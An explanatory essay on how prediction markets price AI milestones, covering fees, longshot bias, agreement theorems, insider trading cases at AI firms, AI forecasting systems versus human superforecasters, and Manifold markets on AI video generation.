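Until April 2025, Kalshi charged traders who accepted an offer 0.07 × *p*(1 − *p*) dollars per contract, where *p* is the price in dollars, and charged nothing to those who posted offers. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that Kalshi later began charging both. The original fee was about a third of a cent on either a 5-cent or a 95-cent contract, which is nearly 7% of the lower price but only 0.35% of the higher one. Adding this fee to the cost of tied-up money would lower the most a trader should pay for the 97% NO contract from 95.1 to 94.8 cents.

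Fees don't necessarily distort the price. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts with a model in which the price equals the true probability, then adds fees. Charging both sides the same amount per trade left the price unchanged, but charging a share of the winnings generally changed it.

In a small market, the displayed price may come from a trade that nobody can repeat. Bürgi and colleagues found that six days before a US inflation report in May 2025, the last trade on Kalshi implied a 28% chance of a figure above 0.3%. By then a buyer had to pay 32 cents for YES, and only $33.60 worth was available at that price. The median contract in their sample attracted $8,982 over its life, so professional investors have little reason to look for mistakes in the price.

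Evidence from US elections suggests that market prices are easier to beat when contracts are new and little traded. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested whether someone could have made money on Kalshi by following published statistical forecasts. None of the forecasts was profitable in the presidential contests, where traders had exchanged more than $200 million. One clearly beat the market in individual House districts, where the contracts were six days old and there was very little trading.

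Limits on how much each person can bet also help wrong prices persist. If an exchange capped stakes at $1,000, a trader who bought NO at 95 cents and correctly believed it had a 97% chance of winning would expect to make about $21, which may not pay for an afternoon's research. Kalshi's licence lets it operate without such limits, unlike the licences of the older markets PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets.

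Some traders might knowingly pay more than they think a contract is worth, to hedge against losses elsewhere. A company that sells video-editing software could lose customers if the ten-minute video model arrived, so it might pay 30 cents for YES while believing the chance is 26%, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. If enough companies did this, the price would overstate the chance of the milestone even though nobody had made a mistake. But their bets would have to be large compared with the rest of the market, and other traders would gain by selling to them.

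Play money removes the reason to hedge, since mana can't replace lost income, and it doesn't seem to make prices much worse. In the 2003 football contest, Wolfers and Zitzewitz tested two imaginary entrants, one copying real-money prices and the other play-money prices. The two entrants took seventh and ninth place against almost 2,000 real players. But football games finish within hours, while a six-month AI question gives a play-money trader much longer to lose interest or forget to sell.

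### How much buyers overpay for unlikely outcomes

Gamblers have long tended to lose more on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it on Kalshi, using 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts between 2021 and April 2025. Buyers lost over 60% of their money on contracts priced below 10 cents and made a small profit on those above 50 cents. Traders who accepted offers lost 31% on average, compared with 10% for those who posted them. The bias seemed weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

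A small error in the probability can cause a large percentage loss. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, buyers lose 40% on average before fees, although the price is only two percentage points too high. Using that price as a forecast would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0004.

On Polymarket, the size of the bias depends on how researchers count it. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. Many Polymarket events contain several markets, such as one for each company that might have the best AI model. The researchers averaged the returns on purchases below 10 cents in three ways:

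| Markets | What counts equally | Average return below 10 cents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Each market | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| All | Each dollar | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| All | Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |
| Technology | Each market | −20.7% | −35.7% to −5.6% |
| Technology | Each dollar | −18.9% | −42.3% to +4.5% |

The overall result changes sign because events with many markets tended to have worse returns on unlikely outcomes, and giving each market equal weight counts those events many times. The technology figures are the closest available evidence for AI milestones, but they come from only 3,656 resolved markets, or 0.6% of the total, and the study doesn't separate AI from other technology. Buyers of technology contracts at 90 cents or more earned about 0.8%.

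Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on both exchanges to measure how the bias changed with the time remaining. The paper compared the log-odds implied by prices with how often the events happened. A slope of 1 means that prices were neither too close to 50% nor too far from it, and a higher slope means that they were too close. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the final hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead.

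Taken alone, a slope of 1.32 turns a 20-cent price into a chance of about 14%. But slopes at that distance ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports, so the same price could imply a chance anywhere from 21% to 8%. Le had no technology category for Kalshi, and his comparison left out the miscellaneous Polymarket group that included technology launches. A trader looking at a six-month AI contract therefore has good reason to suspect that a low price is too high, but no reliable figure for how much to subtract.

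Contracts about what one company will do, such as whether OpenAI will release a model by June, may have a further problem. Edelstein (2026) reports that in a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, traders chose YES about 61% of the time in markets about a named person or company, and YES won about 32% of the time. Those figures don't prove that buyers overpaid, because cheap contracts should usually lose. But Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) concluded in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* that traders systematically bet too much on YES in markets that mostly ended in NO.

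Traders also overpay for combinations. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) used 23 million Kalshi sports trades to study contracts that pay only if several predicted game results all happen. These contracts cost more than the product of the separate prices, and the difference grew with the number of games. A milestone that requires a model to be built, released and tested by outsiders is also a combination, though nobody has shown that traders in AI markets make the same mistake.

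Tied-up money and fees can't explain all of this. The Kalshi prices came from the last ten days of trading, when giving up interest at 4% a year costs about 0.1%. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on unlikely outcomes even in markets without reported fees, and the largest losses were in markets with the most previous trading. In some Polymarket events where only one outcome can win, traders can use the same money to back several bets. If a shortage of cash kept unlikely outcomes expensive, losses should have been smaller in those events, but they were larger. The events may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't rule out a role for cash.

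Bürgi and colleagues could match the Kalshi losses only by assuming that people overestimate small chances. In their preferred version, the average trader's belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so the average trader would judge a 5% chance to be about 9%. This assumption fits the data, but that doesn't prove that misjudgment causes the losses.

### Why reasonable traders might be expected to agree

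The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they share a prior, update it correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. A prior is what someone believes before receiving private evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

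Suppose Ines puts a milestone at 20%, Jonas puts it at 60%, and both numbers are common knowledge. Ines's evidence may vary across the situations that this common knowledge leaves possible, but it must lead her to 20% in every one, or her 20% wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaged over all these situations, the chance of the milestone is therefore 20%. The same argument with Jonas's evidence gives 60%. But both are averages over the same situations, calculated from the same prior, so they can't differ, which means at least one of the conditions must be false.

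The two could agree by using each other's forecasts to infer how strong the other's evidence is. Suppose both started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Ines's evidence divided the odds by four, which took her to 20%, while Jonas's multiplied them by 1.5, which took him to 60%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, combining them gives odds of 0.375 to 1, so both should move to 27%. This is below the 40% midpoint of their forecasts because Ines's evidence was stronger.

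*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, applies similar reasoning to trading. Suppose Jonas offers to buy YES from Ines for 40 cents. At first, she values it at 20 cents and he values it at 60, so both seem to gain. But she should realise that he is offering 40 cents because he has encouraging evidence, and he should realise that she would accept only if hers was discouraging. Once they allow for this, they both value the contract at 27 cents, and Jonas withdraws his offer.

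According to the no-trade theorem, two people with the same prior won't bet against each other if they dislike risk at all and have no other reason to trade. Whatever one side wins, the other loses, so they can't both expect to profit once each knows that the other is willing to trade. New evidence can still change the price without any contracts changing hands, because everyone revises the price at which they would buy or sell.

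Polymarket's 588 million trades show that real markets don't meet these conditions. One reason is that traders have different priors. If Ines starts at 20% because of past product delays and Jonas starts at 60% because of benchmark trends, a leak that doubles the odds moves them to 33% and 75%. They can share every fact they have and still trade with each other. Economists disagree about whether fully rational people could have different priors, but an unprecedented AI milestone has no agreed starting point.

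Traders also know very little about one another's reasoning. An order to buy 500 contracts at 40 cents doesn't reveal why the buyer wants them, and one person can use several accounts. Even if Ines knew that Jonas put the probability at 60%, she couldn't infer the strength of his evidence without knowing his estimate before he saw it. Either of them might also reasonably ignore the other's estimate if they thought the other had misread the rules.

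Other people trade for fun or to hedge, so they don't need to expect a profit. Astral Codex Ten describes a $686,000 market on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Such traders make it worthwhile for better-informed ones to take part, because they are willing to lose money on average. When a stranger offers Ines 40 cents for a contract she values at 20, she can't tell from the offer whether the stranger is trading for fun or to hedge, has a different prior, or works for the company and has already seen the model.

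## Who trades on AI milestones and what they know

The stranger who offers Ines 40 cents may work for the company whose launch she is betting on. Suppose Lena works there and learns in May that her managers have moved a June launch to July. Outsiders put the chance of a June launch at 50%, and Lena puts it at 3%. The 47-point gap comes entirely from what Lena knows, not from different priors or readings of the rules, and it would disappear if she told them. Her employer forbids her to tell them, but she could still trade on the information by buying NO.

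The sums bet on AI milestones are large enough to tempt people. In December 2025, The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

### How a secret reaches the price

Lena's trades can move the price towards the truth even if nobody knows who she is. Suppose Kofi is a market maker, who offers to buy and sell contracts on the June launch, and he initially puts the chance of an on-time launch at 50%. One order in ten comes from an insider who knows the answer, and the rest come from people who buy or sell at random. If the launch is on schedule, 55% of orders will be for YES (all the insiders' orders and half of everyone else's). If it is delayed, only 45% will be. An order to buy YES should therefore raise Kofi's estimate to 55%, and an order to sell it should lower his estimate to 45%. To avoid losing money, he has to charge at least 55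 cents for YES and pay no more than 45 cents for it.

Each further order to buy multiplies his odds by 55/45, so after 11 more orders to buy than to sell, his estimate is about 90%. The calculation is a simple version of a 1985 model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. The share of insiders makes a big difference:

| Orders from insiders | Kofi buys YES at | Kofi sells YES at | Extra buy orders needed to reach 90% |
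|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 cents | 51 cents | 55 |
| 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents | 11 |
| 30% | 35 cents | 65 cents | 4 |

With more insiders, the price becomes accurate sooner, but everyone else trades on worse terms. When 10% of traders are insiders, an insider makes 45 cents on each contract and an ordinary trader loses 5 cents on average. The insider's 45 cents comes from the losses of nine ordinary traders.

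Trading can also create disagreement, because neither Kofi nor anyone watching knows what share of the orders comes from insiders. After the same 11 extra purchases, someone who assumes 2% would raise their estimate of the chance of a launch from 50% to 61%, while someone who assumes 30% would be almost certain of a launch.

### Confirmed and suspected cases

OpenAI has confirmed that it fired an employee who used confidential information on prediction markets. Its head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff about the firing in early 2026, according to a WIRED report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

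In a second case, US prosecutors have charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. He traded as "AlphaRaccoon", and prosecutors say he used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential". The bets reporters describe were on which people would top Google's list of the year's searches, not on AI. Google put him on leave and called such betting a serious breach of its policies, according to *A Google engineer is facing federal charges* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On 2 September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (Slashdot, 2026).

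The same account had also made over $150,000 by picking the exact day in November 2025 on which Google launched its Gemini 3.0 model, according to Gizmodo. Prosecutors didn't mention Gemini in their announcement, so the inference that this bet was based on inside information rests on who owned the account.

The other known cases come entirely from patterns in trading records. Polymarket's trades are public, although the account owners' names are not. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, based on features such as account age and bet size. The positions were on OpenAI events going back to March 2023, including the releases of Sora and GPT-5.

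| Event | Trades | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | Unknown trades by an OpenAI employee | OpenAI confirmed misuse of information and fired the employee |
| Google's 2025 search rankings | One account made about $1.2 million | Criminal charges against a Google engineer |
| Gemini 3.0 launch, November 2025 | The same account made over $150,000 | Suspicion |
| Sam Altman's return to OpenAI, November 2023 | A new account made over $16,000 and never bet again | Suspicion |
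| OpenAI's browser launch, 2025 | 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the last 40 hours | Suspicion |
| GPT-5.2 launch, December 2025 | Four accounts made over $13,000 | Suspicion |

The GPT-5.2 figures come from The Information. A winning bet from a new account is weaker evidence of insider trading than it looks. Suppose 5% of new accounts that bet heavily on a launch belong to insiders, who always win, and the rest win 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 accounts, 50 insiders and 285 others would win, so about 15% of the winners would be insiders. Thirteen new accounts in 40 hours are harder to explain by luck, but one person may have owned all of them. It would also help to know how many new accounts bet on launches that didn't happen, but nobody investigates those.

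Searches of this kind can also miss insiders, who don't always back unlikely outcomes. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 12,355 Polymarket accounts that had bet on unlikely outcomes and classed 556 of them as potential insiders and 760 as bots. It investigated military markets more closely, not AI ones. Spagnuolo allegedly staked $937,688 that one celebrity would not top the search list, at an implied probability of about 85%. That must have been the probability that he would win, because a bet of that size would have made over $5 million at 15%, but made about $165,000 at 85%. Lena's NO contracts would be just as inconspicuous, because launches often miss their deadlines without anyone cheating.

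### Should insiders trade?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once described insiders' knowledge as an advantage of his site, telling Axios that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. On this view, people who only read the price get a better forecast for free, and other traders' losses pay for it. Traders can learn more about when GPT-6 is coming from someone at OpenAI than from another outsider extrapolating a trend.

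An insider improves the forecast more by trading earlier. Suppose a contract that eventually resolves YES trades at 50 cents for six months, then jumps to 95 cents in the last 40 hours, the period in which the 13 accounts bet on OpenAI's browser. Averaged over the whole six months, the Brier score improves only from 0.250 to 0.248, and someone planning around the launch gets less than two days' notice. An insider who traded in May on news of a delay would improve the forecast much more, but would also have longer to profit at other traders' expense.

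Dubach argues in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that insiders drive away other traders, which cancels out the accuracy their information adds. Market makers protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, as Kofi did, and ordinary traders leave because they keep getting bad deals. If enough of them leave, insiders have nobody to trade with and prices stop reflecting their information. Traders haven't abandoned the exchanges so far, but most trading is on sports, where people at AI companies have no special knowledge. Departures from the small AI markets would hardly change the total volume.

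Insiders can also change the event they are betting on. Suppose a market asks whether a model will launch by 30 June, and a manager buys $10,000 worth of NO at 40 cents. If the launch slips to 1 July, the manager makes $15,000. A one-day delay needs little explanation, and the market price would be accurate only because an insider had caused the outcome. This seems a stronger reason to ban staff from trading than the unfairness to other traders, who chose to bet on a question that some people could already answer.

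### The rules in late 2026

Under US commodities law, trading on confidential information is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*). Lena probably owes her employer such a duty, but someone who works out the launch date from public web pages does not. Anyone who uses their influence over an event to affect a contract separately risks liability for manipulation.

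Exchanges can go further than the law. Kalshi's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026), from February, quotes a version of the exchange's rule that bars any insider with "access to material non-public information" about a contract's subject from trading it. The quoted rule doesn't mention deception. Employees of the source named in a contract can't trade it either. For contracts on the "best" AI model, that would presumably cover the staff of LMArena, whose leaderboard decides them. In June, Kalshi announced that it would require traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work and would set up a channel for whistleblowers, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026).

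Kalshi also told Fortune (2026) that it would try to repay affected traders if it recovered penalties in one of its enforcement cases. Polymarket has become stricter too. Its referral of dozens of users to the Justice Department became public in August (Tupikova, 2026).

Employers were slower to respond. Semafor contacted more than 100 businesses, including law firms and banks, in early 2026 and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception. Before it fired the employee, it had updated its policy to ban staff from betting on confidential information. Apple restricted its employees' use of these markets in November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

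### AI systems against human forecasters

Some traders have no inside information but can read much faster than people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in mid-2026, describes forecasting systems that use extra software, called a scaffold, to take a model such as ChatGPT or Claude through a long research process. One, from the company FutureSearch, took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It cited 212 sources and estimated 7%. A rival system from Preseen estimated 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster gave a range of 5 to 10%.

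Metaculus scores AI models and its professional forecasters on the same scale. In May 2026, models without a forecasting scaffold were approaching the combined forecast of ordinary Metaculus users but were well behind the professionals. Metaculus had estimated that adding a scaffold improved forecasts as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Astral Codex Ten extended the trend to July and added those nine months, which put the best AI systems at around 31 points and the professionals at 36. At the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, AI would catch up in five or six months, around the turn of the year. However, the 31 points are projected rather than measured, and several people in the field thought that nine months was too low.

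People and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions each season on subjects such as elections and wars. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions. Partway through the summer cup, only two of the spring's top ten humans were repeating their performance, and a Preseen system called Chestnut was 40th. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win that cup and a 95% chance that one would win a cup before 2030. An AI had already won Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance.

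The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median Superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human standard by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many who expected an early win thought it wouldn't mean much. Good Judgment sells Superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the objections are specific:

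- The human standard comes from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems now answer different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, which adds uncertainty.
- Many questions are about weather, sports or finance, where access to data matters more than judgment.
- New AI results arrive every two weeks, and "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

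An example illustrates the last objection. If a system slightly worse than the human standard has a 5% chance of beating it in any one evaluation, it has a 64% chance of winning at least once in 20 independent evaluations. Evaluations that share questions aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. A single win would still be much weaker evidence that the system had passed the human standard than a lead that lasted several months.

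Good Judgment also points out that Superforecasters still led overall, and by a wide margin on questions taken from prediction markets. It reports Brier scores on those questions of 0.40 for Superforecasters and 0.59 for the nearest AI. Always answering 50% would score better than either, so the intended figures are probably 0.040 and 0.059. Either way, the AI's error was almost 50% larger.

None of these scores covers only questions about AI progress. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AI was good at questions with plenty of data and weak where data were sparse and context mattered. If they are right, AI should be better at forecasting next month's benchmark scores than launch dates. A few people decide those dates in private, so even a system that reads 212 sources can't find them before they are published.

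The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits what anybody can predict. Astral Codex Ten, which cites their prediction, expected a decisive answer within two years. It was less willing to trust AI systems on unusual questions. FutureSearch and Preseen put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%, but Astral Codex Ten considered the question too different from those on which the systems had proved themselves.

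### When programs trade

An AI system can make money without forecasting better than the best people, because it can check hundreds of markets a week for obvious mistakes, while a person may need hours to find one. A founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat it, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest.

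That competition should narrow some disagreements. A program can lower its estimate a little every day that a launch doesn't happen, while a person may leave an old offer in the market for weeks. Programs can also compare prices across sites. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US government order. Briefs (2026) reported that Kalshi traders gave Fable 5 a 58% chance of returning before 1 July, while Polymarket traders gave it a 67% chance of returning to US users by 1 July.

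A program that bought YES on Kalshi at 58 cents and NO on Polymarket at 33 cents would pay 91 cents for the pair. If both contracts covered the same event, exactly one would pay a dollar, and the program would make 9 cents before fees whether or not the model returned. Its purchases would push the two markets' YES prices closer together.

But "before" and "by" may differ by a day, so both bets could lose if Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Kalshi's traders gave a 74% chance of a return by 10 July, 16 points more than their chance of a return before July. At a constant hazard rate, about two of those points fall on 1 July, so the one-day difference would explain only that much of the nine-point gap between the sites. A program that detected the gap but didn't check the rules could still lose 91 cents on a trade it classed as risk-free.

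Prices can also converge without becoming more accurate. Suppose 100 automated accounts each make a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is typically off by 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the accounts use the same underlying model and the same websites, the average is typically off by 9 points, which is barely better than a single account. In mid-2025, for example, accounts that relied on Metaculus' unresolved Sora question could all have made the same mistake of treating Sora as unreleased.

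Other people's trades are harder to learn from when one program can control many accounts. Ines might see a hundred accounts buying at 40 cents and abandon her own estimate of 20% because she assumes so many buyers must know something. If one program controls all of them, she has given up her own evidence for a single estimate.

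## AI video generation: what markets expected and what happened

Insiders have little advantage when a market depends on clips that anyone can watch. Traders in AI video markets mostly had the same evidence, but they disagreed about whether the clips were good enough, how fast they would improve and how the judge would assess them.

### Five seconds of a convincing animal

In Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?*, the researcher Jacy Reese Anthis asked whether AI would be able to make lifelike footage of an animal by the end of 2024. He promised not to trade in the market and wrote unusually detailed rules:

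- The clip had to look like five seconds of a real animal doing something harder than standing or walking, such as a moth flapping its wings, a snake slithering or a whale jumping.
- Most of the animal had to be visible, and the frame rate had to be high enough to judge fast movement.
- One lucky clip wasn't enough, but a company could pick its best examples, and a model that needed ten tries for each would still count.
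- In a compilation of 20 clips presented as real footage, fewer than 10% of casual, attentive viewers should suspect the AI clip.
- The model had to generate something new instead of reproducing real footage.

Anthis added the last rule after a trader pointed out that anyone could train a model to output one real video of a dog, whatever the prompt. The trader suggested requiring success on most reasonable prompts. Anthis preferred not to, because a film studio could still use a model that failed 99 times in 100, and because outsiders can test ordinary prompts only after a company releases its model. He wanted to measure what AI could do, so Sora's ten-month wait for a public release didn't matter here.

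He also said that the viewer test wasn't a strict requirement, because the result would depend on how much people were thinking about AI at the time. If 15% of viewers suspect every animal clip, real footage fails the test too. In practice, traders had to predict what Anthis himself would find convincing.

### From 93% to NO

When OpenAI's early Sora clips appeared, traders asked Anthis whether any qualified, and he said none did. The golden retriever puppies moved too little, snow hid parts of their bodies, and the picture warped and shimmered. A cat's legs were out of step with its torso, and another commenter saw it take two steps with the same foot. Anthis thought the best clip was of a dalmatian, but it only walked, and it passed through some blinds. He wrote that a YES would require Sora to become much better or a competitor to overtake it, and that he personally wouldn't put the chance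 at 93%, the price at the time.

The judge had publicly told traders that their price was too high. One trader thanked him and bought 5 mana of NO. Another bought 10 mana of YES and asked about a clip of a bird.

Traders at 93% may have known that the existing clips fell short and expected better ones within months. But Anthis also had to accept the better clips. Anyone who gave him even a 10% chance of rejecting the best video of the year should have stayed below 90%, however confident they were about the technology. This looks like a clear case of overrating a demonstration. The existing clips were so much better than earlier AI video that their remaining problems seemed small, but the rules were about those problems.

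By September 2024, the price on Manifold had fallen to 66%, and in mid-December it was 48%, which is surprisingly high with about two weeks left. If the September price had reflected a constant hazard rate over the remaining three and a half months, it would have dropped to about 14% by then. Traders may have been betting that Anthis would accept a clip that already existed, in which case the passing weeks made little difference. OpenAI had also just opened Sora to subscribers, so there were many more clips to choose from. Or perhaps hardly anybody was paying attention, since only three new traders joined between the two dates and the total amount traded rose by 295 mana, less than a third of what a new user starts with.

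Anthis resolved the market NO on 31 December. The 93% price had a Brier score of 0.86, compared with 0.44 for the September price and 0.23 for the December price.

### The second attempt

Anthis then repeated the question for 2025 on Manifold, in *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* He kept the rules and added that running would probably not count unless the video was exceptionally good, such as a ten-second close-up in which the animal starts from a walk and viewers can see its muscles and joints move.

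The technology had improved a great deal by the end of that year. In OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company described its new model as more physically accurate than earlier systems, and it could now produce matching speech and sound effects. Google had released Veo 3.1. Around New Year, traders posted more than 20 links to Sora clips, along with several YouTube videos. Anthis didn't watch them all, but he explained what he thought of six:

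| Clip | What Anthis liked | Why he rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian on an obstacle course | Harder movement than in most clips | Its legs went through solid objects |
| Wildlife documentary made with Veo 3.1 | Some of the best movement he had seen, including a squirrel | Almost all walking; the turtle and fish swam for under five seconds |
| Snake in a grocery store | A second or two that wasn't obviously fake | Too brief, and perhaps too few frames per second |
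| Snake in a desert, made with Sora | The likeliest of all to qualify | Too short, with slow and simple movement |
| Whale jumping, made with Sora | – | Under five seconds, and the fins seemed stiff |
| Snow leopard attacking a goat, made with Sora | The leopard moved well | The leopard's movement was too short, and the goat moved like a rag doll |

The traders who wanted YES had a reasonable case. The question was whether AI could make any realistic videos, not whether all its videos were realistic, and Anthis agreed that this was basically correct. The rules let people pick the best results. Anthis also accepted that most output from Sora and Veo was probably new enough, which addressed the concern about copied footage. One trader thought some clips were already good enough, and another asked whether anyone could explain what was wrong with the Sora 2 videos. People also disagreed about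 whether a dog looked realistic. One wrote, "That's just not how a dog moves lmao", while another saw nothing unrealistic about it.

Anthis answered that he still hadn't seen an example that met the criteria. He asked for fewer, better clips and suggested trying an easy movement such as slithering. He resolved the market NO on 30 January 2026.

Five of the six rejections were at least partly because the movement was too short, though Sora 2 could make clips of up to 20 seconds, according to Microsoft documentation cited by the forecasting company FutureSearch. A longer version of the desert snake might have succeeded, although Anthis also found its movement too simple. Strict criteria and the clips people happened to submit therefore contributed more to the NO on 2025 than to the NO on 2024. But strict criteria don't fully explain the 2025 result, since a casual viewer might well notice a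 dog's legs going through an obstacle.

Somebody could have spent a few days generating snakes until two or three passed, but the market's most successful trader made a profit of only 563 mana, so there was little reason to try. A company trying to prove its model could do this would probably have searched much harder. Anthis doesn't seem to have opened another version for 2026, so nobody has run the same test on the newer models.

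### Films on streaming services

Forecasters did better on a question that depended less on video quality. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix* also covered Hulu, Disney+, Max, Apple TV+ and Amazon Prime, with a deadline of 1 September 2023. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and none of the services released one by the deadline.

The rules were fairly generous. The film or episode had to last at least 20 minutes, but it could consist of still images if its makers had used text-to-video technology, and they could feed ordinary video into the generator. AI backgrounds, a few AI scenes or an AI-written script weren't enough. Forecasters could read in the question's introduction that an AI film had already won a jury award at Cannes that year, but they seem to have recognised that a streaming release also required one of six companies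 to acquire such a film and put it online within months.

A final forecast is easier than an early one because it comes just before the question closes. By then, forecasters may have had good reason to think no such release was coming. The final forecast of 1% has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but it doesn't show that the crowd would have been as confident at the start.

In June 2026, traders thought a similar event was much more likely. Solflare's *Which companies will release a Fully AI-generated multi-episode scripted series before 2027?* showed 23% for Amazon, 20% for Netflix and 14% for Disney. If the three decisions were independent, the chance of at least one such series would be 47%. If the companies were all waiting for the same signs that audiences would accept AI series, the chance could be as low as 23%. A trader could therefore have put the overall chance at about one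 in three and still agreed with all three prices.

Which company is named matters a lot in questions like these. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that AI generated over 95% of the more than 120,000 microdramas (short stories made for social media) released in China in the first quarter of 2026. A year earlier the share was close to zero. Some microdramas cost as little as $3,000. Someone who expected AI drama to spread quickly was right about China, but could still lose money on a contract about Netflix.

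The two animal markets and the RAND question all resolved NO, so a forecaster who always said NO would have a perfect record on them, and we can't use them to tell good judgment from habitual pessimism. The animal markets also had the same judge and nearly the same rules, so if Anthis was unusually strict, he was probably strict both times. Even two unrelated events that each have a 50% chance will both fail to happen a quarter of the time. The 93% price is on record because Anthis objected to it, and it may have lasted for weeks or for an hour.

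### A film from one prompt

Scott Alexander's Manifold market on a full-length film, *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full*, has attracted far more traders. By April 2026, about 4,400 people had traded a total of 12 million mana. The market gives the example "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover". The result should be more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film, though viewers may be able to tell that AI made it. The system doesn't have to be public if somebody confirms that it exists.

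Requiring a high-quality film seems to have lowered the market's probability by about 30 percentage points. The market on a high-quality film was at about 40% in February 2024 and between 37% and 39% in April 2025. A companion market, Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality*, stood at 68% in September 2024. It required only a basic plot and a film that people could sit through, with the famously bad *The Room* as the benchmark. The dates don't match exactly, so the comparison is approximate.

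Traders also disagreed about what "to a prompt" means. One asked whether a person could paste in an enormous prompt, and others replied that supplying a full script would defeat the purpose. Another thought a chain of different AI models would count as long as a thousand films averaged no more than 20 seconds of prompting each. On that reading, people could spend years building the system beforehand but couldn't fix individual films.

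In May 2025, soon after Google released Veo 3, the price on Manifold was 38%, hardly changed from before. One trader took this as a sign that the earlier price had been well judged. Another replied that a steady price didn't prove that. Traders might have expected a model as good as Veo 3, or they might have been impressed by it but not thought it brought a two-hour film much closer.

### Sora closes

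On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would end its Sora app and stop selling access to developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), Sora used a lot of computing power when OpenAI was short of it and wanted to focus on fewer products. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reported that the app was losing popularity and that Sora's research team would keep working on simulating the physical world, now to help robots. The app and website closed on 26 April, less than seven months after Sora 2 came out. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, developer access would end on 24 September.

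Some traders in the film market became more pessimistic after the news. One bought 1,500 mana of NO, and another drove the price down and then wondered whether they had acted too quickly. An automated account called Terminator2 posted an estimated chance of 12 to 15%, on the grounds that the company best placed to solve the problem had decided video wasn't worth the computing power.

But OpenAI was no longer leading the field. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. It also says that the Sora team had proposed training a new video model, but the company decided against it because of the cost. So the closure was strong evidence about OpenAI's plans and the economics of video apps, but much weaker evidence about what the best models would be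 able to do by 2028. The closure may still have slowed progress by reducing competition.

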